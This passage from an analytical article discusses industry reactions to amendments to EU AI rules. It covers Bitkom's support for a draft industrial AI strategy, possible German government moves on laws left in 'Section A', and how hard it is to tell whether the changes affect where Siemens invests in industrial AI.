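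The same day, Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy for industrial AI and called for concrete implementation. The timing suggests it was responding to Snabe's blueprint, although Bitkom described the document as a draft strategy. Its support for an investment strategy is compatible with its demand in May for more products to leave Section A, and does not replace that demand.

It is unclear whether Merz's government will press again to move the industrial laws that stayed in Section A, such as the one on pressure equipment. If it does, it will no longer have the August 2026 deadline, which gave governments a reason to compromise in May.

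### Siemens's investment after the law changed

The amended law also makes it possible to test Busch's claim that European regulation was driving Siemens's industrial AI spending abroad, but this will take time. The company's three-year programme should run until about late 2028, a few months after the new machinery requirements are due.

A new Siemens project in Texas or Bavaria would not on its own show whether the change in the law had affected where the company invests, because outsiders have no baseline for its spending by region. Siemens would have to disclose where it had planned to invest before the change and where it invested afterwards. Even then, faster growth in the American market or Busch's objections to the Data Act could explain much of the difference.
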